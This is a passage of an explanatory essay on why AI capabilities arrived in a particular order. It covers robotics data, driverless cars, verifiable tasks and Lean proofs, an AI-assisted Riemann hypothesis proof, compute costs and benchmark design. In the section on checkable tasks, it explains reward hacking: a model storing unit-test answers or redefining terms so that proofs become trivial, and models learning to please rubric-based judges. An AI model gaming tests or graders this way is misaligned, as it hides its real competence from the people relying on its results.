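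Results varied widely around this average. Every model walked the robot to its goal every time, and Astra was perfect at playing a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart. But all the models together put only five dishes in the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts, and no laundry in the washing machine. *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026) found a similar contrast in an earlier version of Astra, which followed navigation instructions with 92% success but struggled to coordinate fingers around an object.

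Progress on real robots has been fast from a low base. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) describes a test by the robotics company XDOF in which a two-armed robot tries 16 tasks 30 times each. GPT-6 Astra averaged 19.6%, and two months later GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 41.2%. The newer model also unfolded a T-shirt, which no model had done in 143 earlier attempts. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) found that the best language model finished one in ten of the hardest tasks on another benchmark, and that each success took about 30 minutes and $115.

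It isn't clear where this skill came from. Playground, which ranks robot-control systems, suspects that the laboratories now train their models specifically on robots, because the newest models control robots much better than their programming scores would predict. It admits that public results can't settle the matter. 未尽研究's *2027年，不让通用模型控制机器人，不算前沿AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic's safety testers instead see robot control as a by-product of general ability that needs no special training. If they are right, models have learned a good deal about moving objects from text, code and images, and the hours of robot recordings in the table were a worse guide to progress than they looked.

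### Driverless cars

Driving data, unlike manipulation data, was never scarce. A car can record camera images and the steering and pedal actions that go with them, and millions of people drive every day. If the amount of data determined the order in which capabilities arrive, self-driving cars should have come early.

By one standard, driverless cars arrived before ChatGPT. Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in October 2020, two years before ChatGPT's release. But the service took many more years to spread to other cities, and Goldberg notes that people still occasionally log in remotely to guide the cars when something unfamiliar happens.

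Nearly all driving data records uneventful driving, and another thousand hours on an empty motorway adds very little. A situation that comes up once in a million miles appears only about a thousand times in a billion miles of recordings, each time in a different form, and a safe car has to handle almost all of them.

Because fatal crashes are rare, it also takes a long time to prove that a driverless car is safe. American roads have about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles driven. A driverless car with the same death rate, *r* per mile, would have a chance of *e*^(−*rm*) of covering *m* miles without a death. That chance drops below 5% when *rm* reaches 3, which takes 250 million miles at the American rate. A company therefore needs about that many miles without a death before the record alone is good evidence that its cars are safer than human drivers. Minor crashes are more common and provide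 evidence sooner, but they are a less direct measure of what people fear.

Early language models had plentiful text to train on, and they could be useful even though they were often wrong, because a user can usually ignore a bad answer and ask again. Driving also had plentiful data, but not the same tolerance for mistakes. Household robots are somewhere in between, since some of their mistakes are harmless, such as folding a shirt badly, and others are dangerous, such as dropping a pan of hot oil.

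### Whether the shortage was a choice

Data on manipulation is missing partly because nobody paid to collect it. Zaremba made this point when he explained that a robotics company would probably have continued the work, and that he still believed in his team's approach. OpenAI wanted the quickest route to general intelligence, so it assigned its people to areas where data already existed.

A rough calculation suggests that the largest technology companies could afford to close the gap. Recording 876 million hours at an assumed wage of $20 an hour would cost about $17.5 billion. The work would occupy some 440,000 people full-time for a year, and giving each of them an $8,000 robot station would add $3.5 billion. The real cost would be higher, because this estimate leaves out supervision, repairs and the difficulty of finding enough different tasks.

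But nobody would have spent that money in 2016, when there was no evidence that it would work. People had already written the web's text for their own reasons, so a laboratory could try pretraining on it for the price of the compute. With robots, somebody had to pay for the data before learning whether the method worked. OpenAI could also point to other obstacles, such as the cost of processing video and the need to react in real time.

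The objection therefore changes the explanation more than the forecast. Cheap data attracts the investment that brings progress, so fields without data progress later. But the order can change quickly once companies decide to pay for data, so a forecaster has to watch for that decision. Xiaomi's 100,000 hours are one sign of it, and another is 未尽研究's report that OpenAI has rebuilt a humanoid robot laboratory.

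### What data would have predicted

A forecaster in 2016 who ranked tasks by how many complete examples people had already recorded would have put conversation, school essays and short programs well before laundry and house wiring, and that order proved correct. The same ranking would have put publishable theorems before house wiring, since libraries are full of proofs and hardly anyone has recorded an electrician's hand movements. The AI researchers in the surveys wrongly put house wiring first.

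Ranking capabilities by available data would have been less useful for predicting dates. Most of the text was already online in 2016, as OpenAI's founders knew, but they were right that conversation needed new algorithms. A large stock of data shows where progress is likely once somebody finds a method that can use it, but it is little help in predicting when that will happen.

A forecaster who ranked tasks by the amount of available data would also have got some of the order wrong. Driverless cars took much longer to become reliable than the amount of driving data suggested. The forecaster would have expected poker to be hard, because there are few good records of expert play with all the cards visible, but programs mastered it early by playing against themselves. There is far more published fiction than research mathematics, and mathematicians' papers leave out most of the dead ends, so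 the forecaster would have expected a great novel before a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. AI systems made up for the missing mathematical examples by generating their own, practising on problems whose answers a computer could check.

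## Why tasks with checkable answers came early

The rules of a game settle who has won, so a program can learn to play well without copying anybody. Mathematics and programming have a similar advantage, because a computer can check a proof or run a program. A model can therefore keep improving at both after it has learned what it can from people's examples.

### Learning without new examples

Suppose a model is asked to write a program that finds the median of a list of numbers. The developers supply two *unit tests*, which are inputs with known correct outputs. Given 3, 1 and 2, the program should return 2, and given 4, 1, 3 and 2, it should return 2.5. The model writes 16 programs, and a computer runs them all in about a second. Perhaps four pass both tests, while the other 12 don't average the two middle numbers when the list has an even length.

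In one common method, each program's score is 1 for passing or 0 for failing, minus the average for the group. The average here is 0.25, so the four successes score 0.75 and the 12 failures score −0.25. Training then adjusts the model's connections so that it tends to write more programs like the successes and fewer like the failures. Nobody had to write a correct program for the model to imitate. The developers repeat this with thousands of other problems, adding harder ones as the model improves.

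Kim's *Rethinking verifiability* distinguishes coding tasks that include test cases from competition mathematics, where the checker has to know the answer in advance. An answer key is no use for an unsolved problem, and it can't show whether a correct answer came from a good argument or a lucky guess.

A proof written in Lean, a programming language for mathematics, needs no answer key because a computer checks every step. Its creator, de Moura (2025), introduces Lean with an example about odd numbers. To prove that the square of an odd number is odd, a model could write the number as 2*k* + 1 and its square as 2(2*k*² + 2*k*) + 1, which is odd by definition. If it writes 2(2*k*² + *k*) + 1 instead, Lean rejects the proof because the algebra is wrong. A model can attempt a theorem thousands of times and learn from the proofs Lean accepts, even if no person has proved the theorem.

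The loop stalls when all 16 attempts fail, because every score equals the average of 0 and the procedure has nothing to adjust. If a model succeeds once in ten attempts, a group of 16 contains at least one success 81% of the time. If it succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, that drops to 1.6%. Pretraining therefore still matters, because the model has to learn enough from people's work to succeed occasionally. Easier problems also help. Google DeepMind's system for the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, which reached silver-medal standard, trained on variations of a contest problem while trying to solve the original.

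Even a successful attempt teaches the model little for the computation it takes. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, reports that the first version of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 used about 12,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) on each problem from an American school mathematics contest, and a later version used about 23,000. A pass or fail at the end gives the model at most one bit of information, whereas in pretraining it gets a correction after every token.

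A model trained with a flawed checker learns to cheat. A program can pass both median tests by storing the two answers instead of calculating them. If one attempt in 1,000 is a correct program and one in 50 stores the answers, the procedure will reward cheating 20 times as often as correct work. More tests make cheating harder, but the programmer Alperen Keles points out that tests cover only what somebody chose to check, and two people would rarely choose the same things. Lean leaves fewer ways to cheat, but a model that could write its own definitions might define "odd" so that every number is odd, which would make the theorem trivial.

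### Wei's rule

In July 2025 the AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, turned this into a forecasting rule. He argued that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and that AI will solve every task that is possible to solve and easy to verify. A task is verifiable to the extent that it meets five conditions:

- everyone agrees what a good solution is
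- checking a solution takes a few seconds
- a computer can check many solutions at once
- the result of the check closely tracks the real quality of the solution
- it is easy to rank solutions from better to worse.

Under the rule, Sudoku, code with thorough tests and competition problems with an answer key come early. So do puzzles such as finding the smallest hexagon that will hold 11 hexagons of side one, which suit Google's AlphaEvolve, a system that generates candidate solutions, scores them and builds on the best. Essays full of factual claims come late, because checking the claims can take longer than writing the essay. Nutrition also comes late, because a diet of bison and broccoli is easy to propose, but finding out whether it is healthy would take years.

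Wei adds that people can make a task easier to check by doing some work in advance, such as writing an answer key or a set of tests. A forecaster who uses his rule therefore has to guess which tasks people will do this work for.

His main evidence is that most AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them. But as he says, a benchmark that was hard to verify would be unlikely to become popular, so there are few hard-to-check benchmarks for comparison. The rule is also hard to disprove because it covers only tasks that are "possible to solve", and a defender can say that any checkable task AI hasn't solved is impossible. He does set a rough deadline: he expects that within a few years AI will solve every solvable problem that meets all five conditions.

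Andrej Karpathy, in *Verifiability*, connects the idea to the economists' older rule. He argues that the best guide to what computers would automate in the 1980s was whether somebody could specify the steps, and that now it is whether somebody can verify the result. For the AI to practice a task, he says, it must be able to start again, make many attempts efficiently and get an automatic reward for each one.

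The difference matters for house wiring. Wiring does fairly well on Wei's list because an electrician with a meter can tell in seconds whether a socket works. Karpathy's conditions correctly place it late, because a robot that drills through a water pipe can't reset the wall and try again.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Bernhard Riemann hypothesized in 1859 that all the zeros of the zeta function, apart from some trivial ones, lie on a single line. The function encodes the prime numbers, and if he was right, mathematicians have the best possible bound on how far the number of primes up to a given size can differ from its expected value.

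In August 2026 Anthropic's model Claude made progress on a question related to the Riemann hypothesis by raising the proven lower bound on the share of zeros that lie on the critical line from 41.6% to 67.2%, according to Channel Insider's *Unreleased Claude Model Makes Breakthrough on 167-Year-Old Math Problem*. Scientific American's *No, AI Didn't Just Solve the Thorniest Problem in Math* reports that Claude tried 650 ideas that failed and had 60 subordinate copies of itself check its approaches, while the people overseeing it did little more than encourage it. Even a bound of 100% wouldn't prove the hypothesis, because a vanishingly small share of the zeros could still lie off the line. The mathematician James Maynard saw "no pathway" from these methods to the hypothesis, and Anthropic didn't expect them to lead to a proof either.

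Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic who had helped review that result, got there by a different route. He started from a method that Sergei Stepanov had used to prove an analogous hypothesis for curves over finite number systems. The method counts points by constructing a polynomial with a repeated zero at each one. A polynomial of degree *D* has at most *D* zeros, counting repeats, so if a zero is repeated *M* times at each of *N* points, *N* can't exceed *D*/*M*. But testing for repeats requires differentiation, and nobody knows how to differentiate a whole number.

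Alpöge's strategy was to combine two ideas that worked in a simplified setting, and he identified the part of the real problem that resembled that setting. From there, he writes, Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". Claude proposed imitating repeated zeros with a chain of *theta lifts*, operations that carry highly symmetrical functions from one mathematical setting to another. For a sum over primes of length *X*, it suggested a chain of length √*X*, so a sum of length one million would need about 1,000 lifts. It also provided much of the technical knowledge, in areas that Alpöge admits he has not mastered. His timeline of the argument runs from 6 October to 16 November.

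He released the proof on 20 November, only as Lean code. A version in ordinary prose had run to more than 250,000 pages, which he considered unreadable. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that volunteers who unpacked the code counted 175,187 files, about 17 million lines and around 819,000 theorems and lemmas, and found no comments in the code.

People could check whether all this was right without reading it all, by answering four questions that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had happened to publish eight days earlier. Does the formal statement mean what mathematicians mean by it? Does the code compile? Does it prove that statement, rather than a similar one? Does the proof rely on a bug in Lean?

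The first question was easier to answer than usual because the formal statement was written before the proof. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes how people wrote a formal statement of the Riemann Hypothesis for Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. On 21 November, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answered all four questions. Dozens of people had compiled the code, two separate tools had matched the theorem to Mathlib's statement, and several independent checkers had accepted the proof. Two of those checkers have been formally proved to be unable to accept a false proof.

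Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that a separate check at the University of Waterloo found no errors and no assumptions beyond Lean's three standard axioms. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a version that was more than 200 times shorter, at about 76,000 lines, and it also passed.

On the same day as Alpöge's release, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, notes that another mathematician had been reading the draft for months, and that people using AI models had reported problems within about eight hours of its posting. The 17 million lines of Lean took a day to certify.

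Checking a proof by computer doesn't explain it. Rubinstein has drafted a 265-page guide in classical language, but it still rests on 13 hypotheses that it doesn't prove. An explanation can also differ from the proof that the computer checked. OpenAI's September 2026 result on the Navier–Stokes equations, another Millennium problem, had both a written proof and a Lean proof. Torres describes work by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showing that the two do not correspond.

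The Riemann proof supports Wei's rule, but only indirectly. No attempt at this proof had ever succeeded, so no training run could have rewarded a model for finishing it. Claude must have acquired its skill on other problems. Alpöge's note describes working with Claude but not how Anthropic trained it, so we don't know how much of that skill came from automatic checking. Claude also had no automatic check on which analogy was worth pursuing, and Alpöge made some of those choices himself. Such guidance is often unnecessary, though. Torres cites a report that most of the hundreds of results OpenAI released in October came from a single prompt.

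### Why forecasters expected it so much later

The researchers surveyed in 2016 and 2023 had put such results decades away, and even people who followed AI closely were surprised in 2026. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently suggested 2050 for an AI-assisted proof. Superforecasters gave a 10% chance that any further Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year. Mowshowitz (2026) adds in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that the forecast on the site Metaculus was the 2040s in July and 2035 just before the announcement, though many of its users rarely update their forecasts.

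Part of the reason is that people judged the problem by how hard it was for mathematicians. Tao said in March that mathematicians prized it partly because a proof seemed to need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. Those two requirements may be very different for a machine. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio, whom Torres cites, said the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. Hardly any person could know all of that well, but a model doesn't have to specialise.

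The earlier survey respondents would also have had to foresee that software would check the proofs. Lean, a program that does this, was three years old in 2016. Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes several years when only two people were adding code to Lean, and a big year in 2021, when the mathematician Peter Scholze asked its users to check a complicated new proof. A researcher in 2016 who imagined a machine proving theorems may well have imagined people marking its work, which would have made practice slow and expensive.

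By late 2026 forecasters knew about Lean and reinforcement learning, but most of them were still off by years. They could have used Wei's rule to predict that mathematics would come early in the order, but not whether this problem would take a month or a decade.

### Tasks that are hard to check

Checkability is a poor guide to what language models learned first. They could write a good school essay well before they could prove new theorems, even though Lean can check a proof and nobody has a comparable checker for essays. This is consistent with Karpathy's view that an unverifiable skill has to come from imitation or generalisation. Checking probably matters most when a model has to get better than the people who wrote its examples.

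In *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, Toner lists tasks with no obvious reward signal, including business strategy, event planning and arranging a child's summer camps. She says progress is also uneven because some work depends on unwritten context, some involves opponents trying to make the system fail, and some is physical. An event planner has to walk around the venue and build relationships with suppliers, so slow progress there wouldn't show that the obstacle was the difficulty of checking results.

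For tasks without checkable answers, developers have tried to build checkers from written grading criteria. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave a model judge a list of criteria for each question and trained another model on the judge's marks. Their best version scored over a quarter higher on a test of medical conversations than a model trained on a single overall mark. DeepSeek used a judge even in mathematics. To train DeepSeekMath-V2, it first trained a model to grade proofs written in ordinary language, and added a check on whether the faults that model reported were real.

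It is easier to get bad work past these judges than past Lean. A model can learn to write whatever the judge scores highly, much as a program can pass its tests by storing the answers, and a judge built from a similar model may miss the same mistakes. Higher scores from a judge are therefore weaker evidence of progress than proofs that compile.

A judge would matter less if skill carried over from checkable tasks to the rest. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, compared more than 20 open models and found that most that did well in mathematics had not made similar gains elsewhere. They then trained copies of one model on mathematics alone. Copies trained by reinforcement learning also did well on other kinds of tasks, while copies trained to imitate worked solutions often lost general abilities. So skill can carry over, depending on the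 training method. But their tests covered tasks such as answering science questions, planning and following instructions, which are much closer to mathematics than devising a legal strategy or writing a novel is.

Evidence from ordinary work is mixed. The low success rate on legal work in the study by Mertens and colleagues fits Wei's rule, but METR found similar progress on messy and tidy tasks, which counts against it. Neither result isolates the effect of carry-over, because laboratories were training their models on many things at once.

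Williams says AI might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". Both could be right, because nobody can test wedding plans by repeating the wedding thousands of times and scoring the results.

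### Where laboratories chose to work

AI laboratories also concentrate their effort on mathematics and programming. Their staff write code, customers pay for coding tools, and a famous proof is good publicity. Perhaps these fields progressed early simply because they attracted more money and talent. Investment also made some of this work checkable. In 2021 Charles Hoskinson gave Carnegie Mellon University $20 million for a centre focused on Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, and volunteers spent years building Mathlib, Lean's library of mathematics.

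Driverless cars are evidence that attention isn't the whole explanation, because companies put enormous effort into them and still needed many years to make them reliable. Their safety is slow to check, which fits Wei's rule, but the delay could also have come from the difficulty of working in the physical world.

Checkability also explains some of the attention researchers gave these tasks. A laboratory can find out within days whether a new training method has improved a model's code, but it might wait years to learn whether a legal strategy was sound, so researchers who want quick results will choose to work on code.

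The two explanations predict different things for law and medicine. If laboratories' attention was the main cause, both fields should catch up soon after laboratories start spending heavily on them. If ease of checking was the main cause, spending will help only to the extent that it buys graders that models can't fool, and it won't remove the years-long wait for drug trial results.

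## How the cost of compute decides what gets built first

AI can take years to learn a task even when there is plenty of data and a reliable way to check results, because someone has to pay for the compute to train and run the model. Companies also have to choose which projects to fund.

### Forecasts from the brain's computing power

For decades, the best-known forecasters of human-level AI assumed that it would arrive soon after computers matched the brain's raw speed. In a 1998 essay, Moravec estimated that a computer would need about a billion instructions per second to do the retina's job. He estimated that the brain is roughly 100,000 times larger, which gives 10¹⁴ instructions per second, and expected cheap computers to reach that speed in the 2020s. A year later, as Erdil recalls, the inventor Ray Kurzweil put the brain at about 10¹⁶ operations per second. He combined this estimate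 with Moore's law, under which the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, and predicted human-level AI in 2029.

Erdil's estimate starts from the brain's 100 trillion connections. Each fires between 1 and 100 times a second, and Erdil counts each firing as roughly one step of arithmetic, or FLOP. That comes to between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, about as much as one H100, the Nvidia chip that many laboratories use. Thirty years is about a billion seconds, so learning until the age of 30 takes between 10²³ and 10²⁵ FLOP. In round numbers, a brain needs 10¹⁵ FLOP per second to run and 10²⁴ FLOP to train.

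He argues that by March 2025 developers had this much compute, and enough data for most tasks, but still lacked a learning algorithm as good as the brain's, which would let them automate any mental task. To guess when they would find one, he assumed that the search would take somewhere between the compute developers had already used, perhaps 10³⁰ FLOP at most, and 10⁴⁵ FLOP, his upper limit for what evolution could have used. He treated each tenfold increase in that range as equally likely to bring success. The range contains 15 such increases, and he expected about three by 2030, which gives a chance of 3/15, or 20%. He halved this to allow for errors in the model, but added that the real chance should be well above 10%, because developers can make up for worse algorithms with more compute.

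The calculation gives a date for AI in general, but not the order in which capabilities will arrive. People use the same brain to wire houses and prove theorems, so a forecaster who looked only at the brain's computing power would expect machines to learn both at about the same time. Erdil gets an order only by asking how good the brain's algorithms are at each task and how much data machines can learn from.

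Moravec tried to predict the order from computing power alone, by comparing robots with animals. He expected robots to match a lizard around 2010, a mouse around 2020, a monkey around 2030 and a human around 2040, with abstract reasoning arriving only in the last generation. But AI could do research mathematics before there were capable household robots. The skills of animals with smaller brains were not easier to copy, even though smaller brains need less compute.

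### The falling price of a given score

Once a model exists, the cost of running it has more influence on the order in which capabilities arrive. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) tracks the lowest price at which any model could reach a given score on a benchmark. In January 2025, an OpenAI model could score 75% on a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Just under 18 months later, another OpenAI model reached the same score for 0.04 cents a question.

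That fall was unusually steep. Roodman (2026) found in *The plunging price of thought* that the price fell about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year, across the five benchmarks in the full report. It fell 16- to 19-fold a year for mathematics and 7- to 10-fold for games and puzzles. The price falls fastest at first, at a rate of 75-fold a year when a model has just reached a score and 4.7-fold two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can charge extra for a new level of performance until competitors catch up.

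Other estimates differ a lot. *The Price of Progress* (2025) puts the fall at 5- to 10-fold a year. It also cites earlier work that found a 24.5-fold fall on one set of mathematics problems and only 3.23-fold on a harder one. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) compiled more than 21,000 posted prices, adjusted them for model quality, and found that they roughly halved each year (a fall of 0.73 log points). The price per completed task stopped falling, because newer models write out so much more reasoning that the savings on each word disappear.

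These results can all be right. Roodman and Bye hold the score fixed and look for the cheapest model that reaches it, while Zhu follows prices across the whole market, where many customers move to better models instead of saving money. A fixed standard is the right one for forecasting when AI will do a particular task cheaply enough. But 13-fold probably overstates how fast costs fall for real work. One reader of Roodman and Bye's article pointed out that a company also pays for failed attempts and for the person who checks the result. Another asked how much of the fall in prices comes from investors covering AI companies' losses.

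### When AI becomes cheaper than a person

Suppose AI can do a task for *c* dollars, a person does it for *w* dollars, and AI's cost falls by a factor of *r* each year. After *t* years AI costs *c*/*r*ᵗ. Setting this equal to *w* and taking logarithms gives the wait until the two cost the same:

*t* = ln(*c*/*w*) / ln(*r*)

If a job costs $3,000 with AI and $20 with a person, the ratio of the two costs, *c*/*w*, is 150. How long it takes for AI to match the person's cost then depends on which rate of cost decline applies.

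| Yearly fall in AI's cost | *r* | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| 13-fold (Roodman and Bye) | 13 | 2.0 years |
| 5-fold (low end of *The Price of Progress*) | 5 | 3.1 years |
| about half (Zhu, adjusted for quality) | 2.08 | 6.9 years |
| one fifth (assumed for hardware) | 1.25 | 22 years |

The last row is a guess at how fast the cost of a robot's motors, joints and sensors might fall, and it may be too optimistic. Roodman and Bye report that AI has become cheaper 18 times as fast as lithium batteries. They must be comparing logarithmic rates, because dividing AI's 13-fold annual price drop by 18 gives a factor below one, which would mean that batteries were getting more expensive. If the rates are logarithmic, battery prices fell about 13% a year, and a robot whose cost fell at that rate would take 35 years to go from $3,000 to $20.

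Today's prices can be a bad guide to the order in which AI capabilities arrive. A robot that costs twice as much as a worker would take about three years to become competitive if its cost fell by a fifth each year. In that time, software that gets 13 times cheaper each year could go from almost 2,900 times the cost of a worker to the same cost. A forecaster who ranked the two tasks by how close AI is to human cost today would wrongly put the robot first.

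An error in the starting cost also matters much more for physical work. If a forecaster underestimates *c* tenfold, the true wait is about 11 months longer when the cost falls 13-fold a year, but ten years longer when it falls by a fifth a year. The wait varies little among digital tasks. Starting from 150 times the human cost, it is about 1.7 years at the fastest rate for mathematics and 2.6 years at the slowest rate for games.

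Many physical tasks have both computing and equipment costs. When Playground tested language models on its hardest robot tasks, each success cost about $115. If that were all computing cost and fell 13-fold a year, it would be under a dollar in two years, while the robot would still cost almost as much as before. The cost that falls more slowly eventually determines when the capability arrives. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* similarly expects the physical parts of scientific research to have advanced proportionally less than the digital parts by 2030. It adds that cheap digital research would give people a strong incentive to remove the physical bottlenecks.

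The formula needs both costs for the same task, and these are hard to get. METR (2026) proposes measuring how an AI agent's results improve as more money is spent on it, then comparing that spending with the cost of getting the same improvement from human labour. Some tasks are still beyond AI at any cost. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, staff tried six models in November 2026 on tasks from their own jobs, and none met the standard they would expect of an employee. For such work *c* doesn't exist yet, and a model has to become capable of the work before it can become cheap enough to use.

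No one could be hired at any wage to prove the Riemann hypothesis, so AI had no human price to beat. A laboratory that badly wants the proof can pay far more than a mathematician's salary for it, and only has to pay once. Someone who wants laundry folded can already have a person do it cheaply, and needs it done every week. These differences in cost would favor AI proving theorems before folding laundry even if both were equally hard for machines.

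### Automation that costs more than it saves

The 23% in Acemoglu's growth estimate came from *Beyond AI Exposure*, a 2024 study of computer vision by Svanberg and colleagues. The study found that 23% of the pay American workers receive for tasks computer vision could do goes to tasks that firms would save money by automating. Erdil describes the figure as the share of exposed tasks worth automating, but it is a share of wages.

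Svanberg and colleagues give the example of a small bakery with five bakers, each earning $48,000 a year and spending about 6% of their time checking the quality of food. A camera system could do all the checking, but it would save about $14,000 a year, much less than it would cost to build and maintain.

Much of that cost is engineering for one customer, so cheaper compute alone wouldn't fix the problem. A chain with a hundred bakeries could spread the cost by using the same system in all of them. Svanberg and colleagues expected automation to speed up if specialist companies sold systems to many firms, and general-purpose models that accept images now make this much easier. So the 23% estimate is probably too low for the end of 2026.

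Fixed costs give companies more reason to automate tasks that huge numbers of people do in a similar way. A company can train one language model and sell it to hundreds of millions of customers, but wiring houses takes a robot on site at each one, and old houses differ from one another. As a result, two tasks that take the same amount of compute can be automated years apart.

### Where the money goes

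Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure between July and September 2026, a rate of about $40 billion a year. In all of 2023, it spent $433 million. A company growing this fast can afford to train for many tasks, but its best researchers can't work on all of them, and its investors want revenue.

Programming has brought in more of that revenue than most uses. Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic, estimated that businesses spent $7.3 billion in 2025 on AI tools for particular departments, $4 billion of it on coding. The laboratories also use AI for their own coding, and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describes OpenAI's internal spending on it as soaring. A better coding model helps a laboratory's staff build the next model, so the laboratory would have a reason to improve it even if nobody else bought it.

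Spending probably enlarged a lead that coding already had rather than created it. Customers bought coding tools partly because the models were already good at programming, which had abundant examples and automatic tests. Robotics had no comparable early product to attract such spending.

### Methods that suit the chips

The equipment researchers already own also affects what they try. Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, called this the *hardware lottery* in a 2020 essay, arguing that an idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, even if it is no better than its rivals. Her main example is neural networks. They ran slowly on the computers of the 1980s, and the popular AI programming languages were better suited to manipulating symbols. Companies developed graphics chips for video games, and researchers found much later that the chips were very good at the large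 multiplications neural networks need.

The same chips now run neural networks fastest when every unit in one layer connects to every unit in the next. They are much less efficient for a *sparse* network, in which most of the possible connections are missing. Erdil suspects that the brain is very sparse, because it has 100 trillion connections but learns with relatively little computation. He also suspects that this sparsity explains much of the brain's advantage over AI. If he is right, today's chips make it harder to copy the methods people use to see and move. Chip companies also design their next products around the methods their customers already use, which reinforces the success of those methods.

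Hooker's argument is hard to test because nobody can rerun the history of AI with different chips. It also leaves open how much better-suited chips would have changed the order in which capabilities arrived. Robots have recently improved a great deal using the same kinds of chips and models as chatbots, which suggests that a lack of data held them back more than the chips did.

### Training compute after Anthropic's disclosure

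In December 2026 Anthropic published figures that make it harder to forecast capabilities from the size of training runs. Kaplan (2026), the company's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has driven most of the growth of capabilities in recent years. Kaplan also revealed that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that were ahead of all others when they came out, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, which is less than outsiders had usually guessed.

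backslashN (2026) says in *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong discussion, that the figure covers reinforcement learning as well as pretraining. Another participant noted that the word "most" does not rule out that Anthropic's largest models used more.

If an H100 costs $2 an hour and runs at 40% of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $140 million. Ten such runs would cost less than 4% of what Anthropic spends on compute each year. The rest pays for experiments, serving customers and building capacity, so the price of the final training run is unlikely to stop a company of this size from training a model for a particular task.

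Kaplan's comparisons between models are more informative about order. He used *pretraining loss*, which measures how badly a model predicts text before any later training. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3, a model with far more training in reasoning, but scored 137 to o3's 149. The scores come from tests with different settings, so small gaps mean little, but the 12-point gap between GPT-4.5 and o3 is big enough to matter. Reinforcement learning caused the difference, and developers choose which tasks to use for it.

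Other researchers still see compute as the main driver of progress. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* describes AI progress as "dominated by scale", which seems to contradict Kaplan's view. Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a cause. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines software progress as needing less training compute to reach the same capability, so a better algorithm reduces the compute needed for the final run. But researchers also need compute to run the experiments that lead to better algorithms.

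In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) built a model in which spending on compute also produces better algorithms. Because compute and METR's time horizons both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025, the model implies that horizons grow in proportion to compute, so a slowdown in compute would slow them too. They have only limited experimental evidence, and they assume that AI can't keep speeding up its own research without more compute. By contrast, Sam McCandlish, another founder of Anthropic, thinks progress may accelerate as AI takes over more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs don't get much bigger, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Kaplan's position is compatible with much of the Whitfill model, since he still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

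Outside estimates of training compute were too high, which is the immediate problem for forecasters. A forecaster who believed that a capability had needed 10²⁷ FLOP, when it had needed 10²⁶, would expect other companies to reach it later than they actually would. The same error would make the next capability look further away than it is.

Correcting the compute estimates would improve the dates in a forecast but not the order in which it expects capabilities to arrive. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP is already 100 times Erdil's middle estimate for training a human brain, yet AI at that scale has advanced much further in mathematics than in wiring houses. Forecasters could probably learn more about which ability comes next from a list of the tasks on which a laboratory uses reinforcement learning than from the size of its training run, but laboratories have even less reason to publish the list.

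## How benchmark design distorts the apparent order

Laboratories rarely say which tasks they train their models on, so outsiders mostly date new capabilities from benchmark scores. But those dates depend on how the benchmarks were designed as well as on what the models can do.

### How designers' choices move the date

Benchmark designers choose tasks, write an answer key or automatic tests, set the conditions and decide what score counts as success. Because they want to run the benchmark on every new model, they favour tasks that a computer can grade cheaply. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) compares this to searching under a streetlight. It cites a finding that METR's time horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter when a model has to work by looking at a screen than in METR's main results, though both double about twice a year. At that pace, the screen-based horizons lag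 the main results by 2.7 to 3.3 years. "Using a computer" would therefore appear to arrive about three years earlier on a test made of text commands than on one made of windows and buttons.

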